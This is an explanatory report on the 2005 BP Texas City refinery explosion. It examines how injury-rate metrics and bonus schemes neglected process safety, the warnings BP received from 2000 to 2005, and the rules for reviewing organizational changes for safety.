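Survey answers were worst at the two refineries with the most managers, which fits the Panel's explanation. But Toledo's answers were worse than Texas City's, though it had changed managers fewer times, and Whiting's operators answered much like Carson's, even though Whiting had four managers in six years. Carson and Cherry Point also had good safety cultures from their time under ARCO, so steady leadership may explain little of their better results. Five refineries are too few to separate these influences, and the survey measured opinions a year after the explosion, not accidents.

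Toledo was the only American refinery that BP owned before the Amoco merger, and it also had five managers in six years, so frequent changes of manager were not limited to the refineries BP acquired later. The South Houston complex was specific to Texas City, but BP created it more than two years after the merger and copied it from one of its own sites.

### The manager who stayed

Don Parus, the last Business Unit Leader, is the main counterexample to the idea that managers who stayed only briefly would ignore a decaying plant. Soon after arriving from London he judged the refinery's infrastructure and equipment to be "in complete decline" and, after consulting managers there, ordered a study of its condition. A new manager has good reason to look for faults, because those he finds are his predecessors'. But Parus was still asking hard questions more than two years later, when he commissioned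 the consultants Telos. He accepted their findings, telling supervisors that the facts were hard to digest and that he took responsibility for them. He also argued against a 25 percent cut in the refinery's capital budget for 2005 and got less than half of the money restored.

His record was mixed. In 2004 the refinery's leaders added a goal of reducing maintenance spending because an industry comparison had shown that Texas City spent about 25 percent more than similar refineries, though an old plant in poor repair could be expected to cost more. He responded to the deaths that year mainly by enforcing work rules more strictly, which did little to improve the equipment. On 17 March 2005, six days before the tower overflowed, he said in his summary of the Telos results for supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

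After the explosion, BP told the Panel that the new managers of Texas City and Toledo would stay for at least five years. In the example of the corroded pipe, such a promise is enough to make replacing the pipe worthwhile. It would have helped Parus less, because he asked for the money but did not have the final say over the budget.

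## What BP measured and paid bonuses for

When Don Parus said in March 2005 that the year's safety performance might be the best ever, he was almost certainly thinking of the injury rate. BP judged refinery safety mainly by that rate, and part of everyone's bonus depended on it.

### The injury rate

The usual measure in the United States is the recordable injury rate. A company takes the number of injuries and illnesses that OSHA requires it to record, multiplies it by 200,000 and divides by the hours its people worked:

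Recordable injury rate = (recordable cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

A hundred people who each work 2,000 hours a year work 200,000 hours in total, so the rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers. A company can use it to compare a large site with a small one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that the rate excludes deaths.

In an invented example, a refinery's 1,800 employees work 3.6 million hours in a year and suffer 18 recordable injuries. The rate is 18 × 200,000 ÷ 3,600,000, or 1.0. If three other employees die in an accident that year, the rate is still 1.0, because the formula leaves out deaths. If the next year has 16 injuries and another three deaths over the same number of hours, the rate falls to 0.89, and the refinery can report an improvement. Counting the deaths would raise the first year's rate only to 1.17, the same increase that three sprained wrists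 needing treatment would cause.

The bigger problem is that the injury rate does not show whether the safeguards against explosions are working. Filling a tower past the top of its gauge does not raise the injury count unless the tower overflows and hurts someone.

Years may pass before that happens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that neglected alarms raise a plant's chance of a major explosion from 1 percent a year to 5 percent. The plant would still have a 77 percent chance of getting through the next five years without one, and its injury rate could fall throughout that time if people wore their harnesses and drove carefully.

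Safety specialists had warned before 2005 that a low injury rate did not mean major hazards were under control. Trevor Kletz, a well-known writer on process safety, had observed that many of the companies whose accidents he described had very low injury rates, which had made them complacent. In 2004 three senior BP process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons of the Grangemouth accidents. They recommended separate indicators for major hazards and warned that measures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety.

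### Contracts and bonuses

BP set its managers' targets in annual performance contracts, which each manager agreed on with their superior. The results counted toward the manager's bonus. According to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, refinery managers down to the level of superintendent, two levels below the plant manager, usually had these contracts.

The contracts gave the most weight to financial results and cost reduction. Health, safety and environment together usually counted for less than 20 percent. The safety part covered deaths, injuries that kept people away from work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents, but the CSB found no process safety measures in it.

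All refinery employees were also in the Variable Pay Plan, which based bonuses on the whole site's results. Cost leadership counted for 50 percent of the bonus and safety for 10 percent. For 2003 and 2004, the plan's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, so a death did not affect the bonus.

The size of the bonus depended on rank. The Panel reported that in 2006 hourly workers typically received a bonus of about 6 percent of base pay, while the target for a refinery manager was 40 percent. If the same levels applied before the explosion, about 0.6 percent of an hourly worker's base pay depended on the injury rate and 3 percent on cost. For the refinery's manager, the shares were 4 percent and 20 percent. Nobody at the refinery earned a bonus for testing alarms or keeping up with inspections.

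The Panel gives a higher weight for safety, about 30 percent in both the contracts and the bonus plan. But it described BP's refineries in general in 2006, while the CSB described Texas City in the years before the explosion, and BP may have raised the weight in between. The CSB's figures are the better guide to the incentives people at Texas City had in March 2005.

Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, and it made a profit of more than $1 billion, the highest in its history. Senior managers raised the site's bonus scores for that year. Parus thanked his supervisors, telling them that their safety efforts had prompted the Group Vice President for refining to "improve all of our payouts!"

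The information that refineries sent to London also included no measures designed to track process safety. Refineries had to report deaths, injuries and illnesses. They also had to report oil spills of more than one barrel and chemical releases large enough to require notifying the local authorities, but BP had set those thresholds with pollution in mind and listed spills under environmental performance. Solomon Associates, the consulting firm whose comparisons BP used to set the refinery's goals, measured operating costs, staffing, energy use and equipment availability, but not process safety.

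In 2004 the refinery's program for improving safety behavior produced 48,000 observations of people at work. Observers recorded whether workers followed the rules and noticed hazards around them, but usually did not look at process safety or what managers were doing.

### The trends from 2002 to 2004

The refinery's process safety group kept its own figures on equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the closure of process safety actions, which are repairs or other changes that a hazard study, audit or accident investigation has called for. Staff close an action when they record it as complete. Closure counted toward the bonus until BP removed it from the formula in 2003.

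In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the visiting chief executive of Refining and Marketing that the site had its "best ever" injury rate. The table compares that claim with other figures from the CSB and the Panel.

| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | Higher than in 2004 | "Best ever", as of July |
| Losses of containment (leaks and spills from equipment) | 399 | 607 |
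| Process safety actions closed, against a target of 90% | 95% | 79% |
| Major incidents announced | 2 | 5 |
| Near misses reported | 701 | 1,801 |

Losses of containment at the Texas City refinery rose by 52 percent in two years. At the end of 2004, the refinery had closed only a third of the actions from its process safety investigations, and the isomerization unit had closed 31 percent. By August 2004, Texas City had accounted for $136 million in process safety losses, more than 90 percent of the total for all of BP's refineries.

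The count of leaks depends on people reporting them. Reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances, more than doubled over the same two years. The refinery may have become more dangerous, but people may also have become more willing to report, which could explain part of the rise in leaks.

Many incidents still appear to have gone unreported. In the Panel's survey, 47 percent of operators at Texas City agreed that workers generally did not bother to report minor process incidents. From 2000 to 2005, the refinery had 14 major incidents but recorded only five "high potential" incidents, meaning events that would most probably have ended in a major incident. A site should normally have far more close calls than major incidents, so people were probably failing to notice or report the most serious close calls.

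Major incidents are harder to overlook than small leaks, and whether actions were closed does not depend on anyone reporting a leak. Both measures got worse, so process safety very likely did decline, though the 52 percent figure may overstate or understate how much.

The injury rate may also be unreliable because a bonus that falls when a colleague reports an injury gives everyone a small reason to discourage the report. BP's investigators wrote after the March 2004 fire that the refinery's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes", though they were not writing specifically about injuries. Some of the improvement in the rate was probably real. In a statement that CBS News quoted, the Panel credited BP with significant improvements in injury rates but said the company had "mistakenly interpreted" them as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

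The site's process safety manager said that the closure rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula. The timing fits, and he followed the figure more closely than anyone else, but he had an interest in getting the measure restored. The refinery's staff shortage and the new actions created by the 2004 accidents could also have slowed the work. Separating these causes would require a comparison with a similar refinery that kept the measure in its bonus plan.

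Paying bonuses for closing work orders might not have led to many more repairs either. The CSB found that maintenance staff could close a job in BP's system even if they had not finished it, so some might have closed unfinished jobs to earn the money.

The bonus plan is also hard to connect to what happened on 23 March. The supervisors who put off repairing the gauge and stopped the alarm checks said they lacked time. Nothing suggests that they were thinking about their bonuses, although a plan that based half its weight on cost would hardly have encouraged them to delay the startup. The effect of measuring injury rates is clearer among senior executives, who considered intervening at Texas City but held back because the rates were improving.

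In early 2005, managers added the closure of process safety actions to the refinery's 1,000-day goals, after the refinery's operations manager told a senior refining executive that he was concerned about the figures. The refinery had not reported results for the new goal when the tower overflowed.

### What replaced the injury rate

Safety specialists distinguish between lagging indicators, which measure failures that have already happened, and leading indicators, which measure whether safeguards are working. Injuries, leaks and near misses are lagging indicators. The share of alarms tested on schedule is a leading indicator.

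A useful lagging indicator for the raffinate splitter would have been the number of startups in which the liquid rose above the gauge's range, which happened in 15 of the 19 startups the CSB examined. The process safety group planned to track departures from safe operating limits but had not begun by March 2005. A useful leading indicator would have been the share of instrument checks that technicians actually completed before each startup.

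Leading indicators can mislead too. As the Panel noted, equipment can fail even when its inspections are up to date. Britain's safety regulator therefore recommends using leading and lagging indicators together. If a plant completes all its pipe inspections on time but the pipes keep leaking, the inspections are probably missing something.

Other companies also relied on injury rates, and in 2005 the industry had no accepted measure of process safety to use instead. In 2007 the CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers, the main refinery workers' union, develop one together. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, published a guide that December, and the CCPS says its definitions became the basis of the API standard, *Recommended Practice 754*. The API published the standard in April 2010 and revised it in 2016 and 2021.

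The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. The last column of the table applies them to Texas City as an illustration.

| Tier | What it covers | Who defines the indicators | Intended use | Possible example at Texas City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with greater consequences | The standard | Public reporting | The release of 23 March 2005 |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | The standard | Public reporting | A smaller leak of flammable liquid |
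| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Each company | Internal | A startup with the liquid above the range of the gauge |
| 4 | Day-to-day discipline and management systems | Each company | Internal | The share of process safety actions closed |

A company must have Tier 4 indicators to comply with the standard. Keim, who testified for the API, listed the closure of process safety actions first among his examples, so an industry representative now recommends a measure that BP dropped from its bonus formula in 2003. BP began to track fires and explosions, leaks, and overdue inspections and tests.

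The main weakness of the standard is that both public tiers use lagging indicators. A regulator or a neighbor can find out how many serious leaks a company has had, but not whether it is testing its alarms. Each company chooses its own indicators for the other two tiers, so they would be hard to compare between companies even if they were published. A company could also choose measures on which it already does well.

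Chemical Processing reported that users of the first edition asked for more guidance on the Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators. The third edition mainly added a new way of classifying released chemicals, a requirement to weight events by severity, more detail on causes, and coverage of chemical plants that do not process petroleum. These changes should make the figures on past releases more useful, but they do not make leading indicators comparable between companies.

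The standard also lacks the broad backing the CSB had asked for. Slides by Keim show that the three unions on the drafting committee, including the United Steelworkers, withdrew on 4 August 2009. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) says the committee had no community leaders, regulators or environmental groups, although the API had invited a wide range of participants. The companies whose performance the standard measures therefore had most of the say in writing it. In October 2022 the CSB nevertheless accepted the standard as an "acceptable alternative" to what it had recommended and closed the matter.

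## The warnings of 2000 to 2005 and what was done with them

BP left process safety out of its bonuses, but between 2000 and 2005 its managers received a series of studies, audits and accident reports that described serious safety problems at the Texas City refinery. They had ordered several of these themselves. They acted on most of them, but rarely in a way that made the process units safer.

### Grangemouth

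The first warning came from Grangemouth, BP's refining and chemicals complex in Scotland, which had three serious incidents within two weeks in 2000. On 29 May a damaged underground cable failed and cut off power to the refinery and several chemical plants. On 7 June a steam pipe burst beside a public road, which stayed closed for two weeks. On 10 June a pipe connection failed while operators were restarting the refinery's catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Vapor leaked and caught fire. None of the incidents caused a serious injury.

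The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, led the official investigation. Two BP companies pleaded guilty to safety offenses, and in January 2002 a Scottish court fined them £1 million in total. HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report* (2003) traced the fire to a fitting of the wrong type that dated from the 1950s. Later changes had left the pipe poorly supported, and frequent startups and shutdowns had probably worn out the joint. The investigators also thought the site overrated its own safety. Its managers had cut injuries to a very low level and did not distinguish that success from the control of major hazards.

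HSE could not publish its report until the prosecution was over, but it sent BP its findings and recommendations in February 2001, four years before the Texas City explosion. It recommended that the whole BP group develop performance measures for major hazards, review whether its audits covered them, and review how it would launch special audits at sites where performance was getting worse. It also wanted managers to know when they should consider shutting down a plant or not restarting it.

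In May 2001 BP issued a process safety standard for all its sites. Texas City compared the standard with its existing program, decided the program already covered everything and changed nothing, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB). BP also told HSE that it planned to report two new process safety measures at group level, but Texas City's contracts and bonus plan still had none in 2004. The CSB found that a number of BP managers, including senior executives, knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth.

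The Grangemouth site itself did much more, according to *Lessons from Grangemouth* by Macnaughton and Watson (2004), two of BP's process safety staff. In September 2000 the site set up a committee to deal only with process safety. After about 18 months the members realized they were too far removed from the managers who ran the plants to make effective decisions, so the site rebuilt the committee around people who controlled staff and money. The committee tracked leaks and overdue inspections, and the site's 2003 performance contract included both.

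Macnaughton and Watson were describing their own employer's success, so their account calls for some caution. But it shows that BP could put process safety into a performance contract, and did so at the site where the accidents had happened. The first committee followed a template from Amoco's refining business. Amoco's methods had reached Scotland through the merger, after which BP broke up Amoco's central process safety group.

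It is less clear whether cost cutting contributed to the Grangemouth incidents. HSE found no evidence that low investment or staff cuts had played a part, and BP showed HSE that its investment was above industry benchmarks. However, the three BP engineers who wrote about the lessons of Grangemouth in 2004 said safety had been "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions". Both could be right, because a site can spend a lot in total and still neglect old pipes. HSE also found that the oil business at Grangemouth favored the short-term benefits of cost and speed, and put more effort into new projects than into reviewing and improving its existing plant.

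The CSB also cites HSE's criticism of decentralized management as if it applied to the whole of BP. HSE was describing the three businesses that shared the Grangemouth site, and it approved of the group's written policies. The Grangemouth report is therefore better evidence about the danger of relying on injury rates than about how BP was organized as a whole.

### The 2002 study

In a 2001 presentation, Texas City managers predicted that a worker would be killed within three to four years unless safety improved significantly. They blamed unsafe acts for 90 percent of injuries and asked more workers to take part in the behavior program.

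A much more detailed warning came in August 2002 from the study that Don Parus ordered soon after he arrived. The study team was seriously concerned about a major incident because the site had more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001. The refinery counted 399 losses of containment in 2002 alone, so the team must have used a much narrower definition. It also found that many inspections were overdue and that known reliability problems, including some with instruments, needed attention. Personal safety was excellent. The team described the site's leaders as having a "can do" culture with a "can't finish" approach to change.

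BP shared the study with executives in London. The study team recommended spending an extra $235 million on maintenance, mostly for the storage tanks, docks and utilities that serve the process units. The team also proposed another study to find out what the process units themselves needed, but nobody carried it out.

The refinery's managers wrote that the five-year, $150 million repair plan of 2003 must be "the last disaster recovery project at Texas City", but they asked for nothing specific to deal with the condition of the process units. By the start of 2005, BP had spent only a small part of the capital it had allocated to the infrastructure projects.

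There were sensible reasons to begin with infrastructure. It received some of the lowest reliability scores in a 2003 assessment of maintenance across the site. The study team had also estimated the cost of the infrastructure work, and managers can more easily approve a project with a cost estimate than one without. But the assessment found fairly low scores in all areas. The West Plant, which included the isomerization unit, fell below the minimum acceptable score on 22 of 24 elements, and its representatives said that reliability improvements were usually cut. Four major incidents in 2004 and 2005 involved equipment in poor condition, and all four were in process units.

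After the study, BP staff traced the refinery's condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending. But in October 2002 the vice president for refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode", and refining leaders in London warned the refineries to curb spending. The West Plant manager told his supervisors not to compromise safety, but also to stop new training courses.

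### The audits of 2003 and 2004

In September 2003 BP auditors checked the South Houston complex against the company's main safety policy. They found the refinery's infrastructure and equipment in poor condition. They also described a "checkbook mentality" across most of the site, meaning that managers spent the money they had instead of asking for a budget large enough to deal with the risks they knew about. Safety actions stayed overdue without anyone intervening.

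The auditors' first recommendation was that the site's leaders stop tolerating exceptions to safety standards and treat overdue actions, overdue critical inspections and unaddressed major risks as unacceptable. Parus was disappointed with the audit's results because "many things have shown up before". The refinery responded to the recommendation in 2004 with a program that dealt largely with workers' behavior. It pointed to measures in the 2005 budget, more than a year after the audit, to address the poor condition of the equipment.

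Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, told a congressional subcommittee that at least one executive member of BP's board had seen audits showing that a lack of investment was compromising safety at Texas City (Merritt, 2007, *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*). She said BP's executives had nevertheless challenged the refineries to cut their 2005 budgets by another 25 percent.

In March 2004, BP's internal auditors in London summarized 35 safety audits from across the company, including the one at South Houston. They found four common problems: widespread tolerance of breaking basic safety rules, poorly run safety management systems, leaders who lacked the competence to manage safety, and too little monitoring. Problems with leadership and accountability appeared in 28 of the 35 business units. The auditors also reported that business units did not understand or address their major hazards.

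Of the four problems, the chief executive of Refining and Marketing concentrated on rule breaking, the one that managers could most easily blame on the workforce. He told his Business Unit Leaders to review vehicle safety and the control of hazardous work, and to make sure everyone complied with BP's Golden Rules of Safety. These mostly covered personal safety during jobs such as lifting, working at heights and entering confined spaces.

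### Compliance Delivery and Just Culture

Texas City reviewed its compliance with the Golden Rules in May 2004. The reviewers found that workers generally followed the rules, though practice varied between units. They urged the site's leaders to make clear that productivity did not excuse breaking the rules. Parus responded in June with two programs. "Compliance Delivery" held the workforce to the site's rules, and "Just Culture" set out how managers should discipline people who broke them.

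James Reason, the psychologist whose idea of the organizational accident the CSB adopted, uses "just culture" to mean a workplace that builds trust by protecting people who report errors and punishing only reckless or similarly serious behavior. Texas City's policy also spared genuine mistakes and punished only willful breaches. But Parus introduced it as part of a "culture of discipline" and increased the use of punishment, which was unlikely to make workers feel safer admitting errors.

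Accidents that year show that the programs had little to do with the refinery's main hazards. Workers had found a thinning pipe before the furnace fire in March, but BP restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. In May a contractor fell to his death inside a tower, the kind of accident the Golden Rules were meant to prevent.

In September three workers opened a pipe on a pump that they believed they had isolated. A closed valve was leaking hot water and steam, and a one-way valve in front of it hid the pressure from them. The pipe had no bleed valve between the two, so the workers could not check whether it was safe to open. Two of them died. Parus concluded that they had followed established procedures and broken no work rules.

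This accident should have cast doubt on the whole approach, since stricter enforcement cannot prevent an accident in which everyone follows the rules. Yet in October Parus met BP's senior refining and marketing executives to go over a presentation that blamed the deaths mainly on casual compliance and workers' tolerance of risk, and cited the two programs as the solution.

The programs also saved money. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the chief executive of Refining and Marketing that they would rely on people and procedures wherever possible instead of buying new equipment. They acknowledged that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error". The raffinate splitter already depended on operators in this way.

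Enforcing rules was a reasonable goal, because a program that checked whether people had finished the alarm tests and the safety review could well have stopped the startup on 23 March 2005. But Compliance Delivery focused on workers' behavior and personal safety, and several of the people who skipped essential checks that day were supervisors or managers.

### The last months

In September 2004, a presentation to BP's refining leaders classed Texas City as high risk and argued that process safety was as important as personal safety. In November, the refinery's leaders showed all their supervisors photographs of the 23 people who had died there in 30 years, along with a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work". The actions they proposed again emphasized following work rules.

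In February 2005 two of BP's refining vice presidents visited Houston, where the refinery's managers described the Telos findings, the three deaths and the poor record on process safety actions. The managers also asked them to use the 2006 budget to restore another $41 million of the cuts.

On 20 February the health and safety manager wrote in an email, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening". The department's business plan for 2005, dated 15 March, eight days before the splitter overflowed, listed as a key risk that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. It also listed the inspection of safety-critical instruments and the competence of operators and supervisors as risks.

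### Bad news on its way up

The plan also noted a risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". The BP team that investigated the March 2004 fire wrote that "bad news is not encouraged". In January 2005 the refinery's maintenance manager said that the site still had some way to go to get away from a punitive culture. The CSB found eight earlier incidents involving the isomerization unit's blowdown system, three of which were not in any BP database. The refinery had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

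Fear was only part of the problem. People were still reporting many near misses, and Parus himself gave his superiors a good deal of bad news. But the 2004 report on risks that Refining and Marketing sent to John Browne, the Group Chief Executive, described "real advancements" in safety that year and did not mention the three major accidents at Texas City or the three deaths.

Refining executives knew about the deaths but took the improving injury rates as a reason not to intervene further, a mistake that HSE had pointed out to BP in February 2001.

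### Were the warnings as clear then as they look now?

Investigators who know about an explosion tend to pick out documents that seem to predict it, and some of these predictions were less impressive than they sound. The refinery had lost 23 workers in 30 years, an average of one every 16 months. Merritt counted ten deaths in the 20 years before the explosion, or one every two years. A forecast of a death within 12 to 18 months was therefore close to the refinery's usual rate, and another fatal fall would have fulfilled it. The 2002 study and the February 2005 email are better evidence of foresight because both refer to a larger accident.

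Bad audits were not unusual at BP either. If 28 of the 35 business units had leadership problems, an executive in London could not have identified from that finding alone which site was about to have a disaster. Teams from other BP sites also spent a week auditing process safety at Texas City in 2001 and again in 2004, and neither reported a finding specific to the isomerization unit.

By the autumn of 2004, Texas City accounted for nearly all of the process safety losses at BP's refineries, and an industry comparison ranked it 79th of 82 American refineries for equipment availability. The warnings had covered most of the weaknesses that contributed to the explosion, but did not identify where those weaknesses would lead to an accident.

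| Failure on 23 March 2005 | Earlier warning about the same kind of weakness |
|---|---|
| Supervisors put off repairing the level gauge | The 2002 study team listed instruments among the known reliability problems |
| The startup procedure did not match what crews did | Auditors found out-of-date procedures in 2001 and recommended checking those of every unit |
| Nobody had reported earlier startups with the liquid above the gauge's range | The 2002 study team recommended setting operating limits and reporting near misses around them |
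| The operator had no training on overfilling the tower | Auditors found training deficient in most areas in 2003 |
| Contractors occupied a trailer before staff had finished its safety review | Auditors found in March 2004 that staff were making changes before completing the reviews |

BP already had a way to respond to such warnings. Two days after the fire at Grangemouth in 2000, it set up a task force of about 30 experts, nearly all from outside the site, who examined every unit there in eight weeks. Units that were shut down could not restart until staff had made the urgent repairs. In February 2001, HSE wrote to BP recommending that it be ready to send in such a team before an accident. To do so at Texas City in the autumn of 2004, BP would not have needed to predict that the raffinate splitter would overflow. The same restart rule would have applied to a tower with a faulty gauge and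 a sight glass too dirty to read.

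## Reviewing an organizational change for safety before making it

BP's task force at Grangemouth examined equipment that had already decayed. A company can also assess how a merger, staff cut or smaller budget will affect its safeguards before it makes the change. BP's own rules called for this. The group's safety policy required managers to keep operations safe through organizational changes. The management-of-change procedure at Texas City covered personnel, staffing, organization and outsourcing, although staff mostly used it for altering equipment or moving buildings.

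The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery seldom used the procedure for reviewing organizational changes. Managers discussed changes in leaders or reporting lines but generally did not review them formally, and they adopted a strategy of cutting costs after the merger without a formal review. The Board concluded that the explosion would have been "less likely to occur" if BP had reviewed its changes to personnel, policy and organization for safety.

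People inside BP had noticed the problem. The 2002 study team found high overtime and absenteeism at Texas City, traced them to reduced staffing, and called for safety reviews of changes to personnel and organization. In March 2004 BP's internal auditors reported that business units across the company were unclear about what counted as an organizational change. Leaving a post empty for a year is less obviously a change than replacing a valve.

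### How such a review works

In 1992 fires killed five employees at Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, England, while workers were cleaning a vessel that contained unstable sludge. The company had recently reorganized, and inexperienced team leaders had arranged the job under an overworked area manager. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a short 2003 guide from HSE for companies that run hazardous sites, begins with this case. It divides the management of an organizational change into getting organized, assessing the risks, and carrying out and monitoring the change.

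Getting organized means deciding early who will do what. HSE wants a senior, influential manager to sponsor the safety side of the change, and higher-level approval for changes that matter more to safety. Workers, including contractors, should take part in the decisions because they know things about their jobs that nobody has written down. HSE also recommends that independent experts challenge the plan, because managers find it hard to be objective when they are enthusiastic about a change or when a parent company is pressing them on budgets.

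The risk assessment begins with a map of tasks. Reviewers list everyone the change affects, what each of them does, including paperwork and emergency duties, and the skills and time each task requires. They then match every task to a person in the new organization. The map should show tasks with nobody assigned, people who need training, and people who will have too much to do.

Suppose a plant abolishes the post of night supervisor. The supervisor authorized maintenance jobs, trained new operators and took charge in an emergency until the fire crew arrived. Day staff can take over the training and most of the authorizations. If the emergency role goes to the control board operator, the map will show that one person has to direct the response and shut down the unit at the same time.

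Reviewers then test the new arrangement against upsets and emergencies by talking through realistic scenarios or running exercises. HSE warns companies not to staff only for normal operation. A refinery crew that copes easily during normal operation may be too small for a startup.

Before the change, the company also chooses indicators that would show its safeguards weakening, such as overtime or the maintenance backlog, and starts measuring them to get a baseline. It should make the change in phases and keep the old staff until their replacements are trained. HSE suggests checking again six months to a year afterwards, because the effects can be slow to appear, and tells companies to be ready to reverse the decision.

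An important gap in the guide is that HSE does not ask a company to name someone who can stop the change. The sponsor has to make sure safety gets enough attention and resources, but that duty does not include the power to veto the change. A sponsor who reports to the executive behind the change will also find it hard to oppose that executive.

HSE published its guide four years after BP set its 1999 cost target, but American companies already had a similar guide. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's trade body, published *Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change* in 1998, the year BP and Amoco agreed to merge. The guide described eight steps, from writing down the purpose and scope of the change to monitoring it afterwards. Just before the change, the plant would do the equivalent of a pre-startup safety review, and its managers would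 then give final approval. The association had recommended in 1993 that companies include organizational changes in their management-of-change systems.

More recent guidance takes the same approach. HSE's web page *Why is organisational change an issue?* still lists the 2003 guide as core guidance for major hazard sites. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020) gives moving specialist staff away from a facility as an example of a large organizational change. BP did something similar in 2001, when it put Texas City's process safety specialists into a group that served five plants.

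### The 1999 cost target as a test case

In 1999 John Browne told business units to cut their 2001 cash costs to at least 25 percent below the 1998 level. Nobody reviewed the target for safety, but the CSB's list of cuts at Texas City indicates much of what a review would have covered.

A safety review is useful only if managers are willing to change the plan, so BP would have had to treat the 25 percent target as a proposal from the start. The chief executive of Refining and Marketing had instead told the refining executives that it was more of a directive than a loose goal.

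The table shows part of the task map. The third column lists the questions reviewers could have asked in 1999, and the last column lists what BP's staff or the CSB later found.

| Safety-critical task | What changed | Question for the reviewers | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operators | Texas City cut its central training organization and courses | Who will train operators for startups and upsets? | Training was deficient in most areas in 2003 |
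| Inspecting equipment | Texas City cut inspection staff | Which inspections will the remaining staff miss? | Many inspections were overdue in 2002 |
| Making repairs during shutdowns | Texas City cut turnarounds and maintenance staff | Which repairs cannot wait for the next shutdown? | West Plant staff said in 2003 that reliability improvements were usually cut |
| Updating Amoco's engineering specifications | BP broke up Amoco's central safety organization | Who will keep them up to date? | Former Amoco refineries went on using specifications that nobody updated |
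| Running the control board | Managers combined two operators' jobs | Can one person handle a startup? | One operator was running three units on 23 March 2005 |

The engineering specifications are the clearest example of work that no longer had anyone responsible for it. A reviewer could have spotted the problem by comparing the old and new organization charts, without any knowledge of refining. The row on repairs requires far more judgment, because the answer depends on the condition of individual pipes and vessels.

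A scenario test of the control board would have needed only simple arithmetic. By BP's own estimate, routine work on the three units left the operator an hour and a half of a 12-hour shift, or seven and a half minutes in each hour if that work was spread evenly. On the day of the explosion, about three and a half hours passed between when the crew began pumping in more liquid and when the cloud ignited. At that rate, the operator had about 26 minutes to spare for the startup. Any more attention to the splitter would have had to be taken from the other two units.

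HSE's advice to make changes in phases would have raised doubts about the pace of the cuts. Browne had given the business units until 2001, but Texas City made nearly the whole cut in the first year, while BP was also replacing Amoco's safety organization. Its written strategy was to cut costs faster than other refiners. A slower schedule would have let managers see the effects of the first cuts before making more.

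Overtime is one of HSE's example indicators, and by 2002 the study team was reporting high overtime as a result of the staff cuts. A check in 2000 might have caught the same trend. The hydrocarbon releases of 2000 and 2001 would have been another reason to review the plan.

A review would most likely have led to a smaller or slower cut that spared inspection and operator training. BP might still have reduced total costs by finding savings in areas with no bearing on major hazards. This reconstruction benefits from hindsight, since the table lists only tasks that later went wrong. Reviewers in 1999 would have had a much longer list and might have rated some of these tasks as minor.

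It is also unclear who could have acted on the result of a review. The superintendent who authorized changes in his part of the refinery could refuse to let a trailer move in beside a unit, but he had no power over a target set in London. One of BP's refinery leaders refused to make the full 25 percent cut because he considered it unsafe after years of reductions. He acted on his own judgment, so the outcome at each refinery depended on who ran it.

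### What the law requires

OSHA holds that the federal process safety standard can apply to mergers and to changes in staffing or budgets, although the standard does not list them. Richard Fairfax, then the agency's director of enforcement programs, explained how in *Management of Organizational Change* (2009), a memo to OSHA's regional administrators. An employer must do a review if an organizational change leads to a change that the standard does list, such as one in equipment or procedures. For example, a company has to do a review if it cuts so many operators that those who remain can no longer follow the existing procedures, or if a smaller maintenance budget leads it to test equipment less often.

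Fairfax wrote that the memo did not add to the types of change the standard covered. Some of the 1999 cuts at Texas City may therefore already have needed a review under OSHA's reading. The CSB, however, said the standard did not require BP to review broader organizational and policy changes.

Even OSHA's reading leaves large gaps. A refinery must review a formal decision to inspect its pipes every four years instead of every two, because that changes a procedure, but not a failure to keep up with the two-year schedule. Texas City's inspections were overdue, which can violate other parts of the standard but does not trigger a review of the budget that caused the delay. Fairfax also excluded changes to corporate staff whose duties do not relate to operations or maintenance. A company could try to use that exclusion for a reorganization like the one that broke up Amoco's central process safety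 group.

In 2007 the CSB recommended that OSHA amend the standard to require reviews of organizational changes that may affect process safety, including mergers, acquisitions, reorganizations, changes in staffing levels or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts. OSHA replied that the standard already covered such changes and offered the memo instead. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), the Board rejected this response in July 2013 and gave the recommendation the status "Open – Unacceptable Response". A memo is much easier to withdraw than a regulation. The Board also feared that an employer contesting a citation could argue that OSHA had not given fair warning of the duty and had in effect written a new rule without the legally required public consultation.

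OSHA was only partly responsible for its slowness. At the July 2013 meeting, the Board found OSHA's responses to seven recommendations unacceptable, and many speakers asked the Board to consider the political and procedural obstacles OSHA faced in writing rules, the magazine Safety+Health reported. OSHA did consider extending reviews to organizational changes, and ISHN published the Board's thanks. In November 2022, the CSB (2022) was still commenting on OSHA's plans to modernize the standard.

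By March 2025 the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City. The only one still open was the one on organizational change. Its status had not changed since 2013, and the Board was asking OSHA to include it in the next revision of the standard. Only a vote of the Board can close a recommendation, according to the CSB's *Recommendations* page. The Board has continued to address how process safety is managed above the plant level. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* include a recommendation from an August 2026 report that Nippon Steel North America set up a corporate process safety program with regular audits of its facilities.

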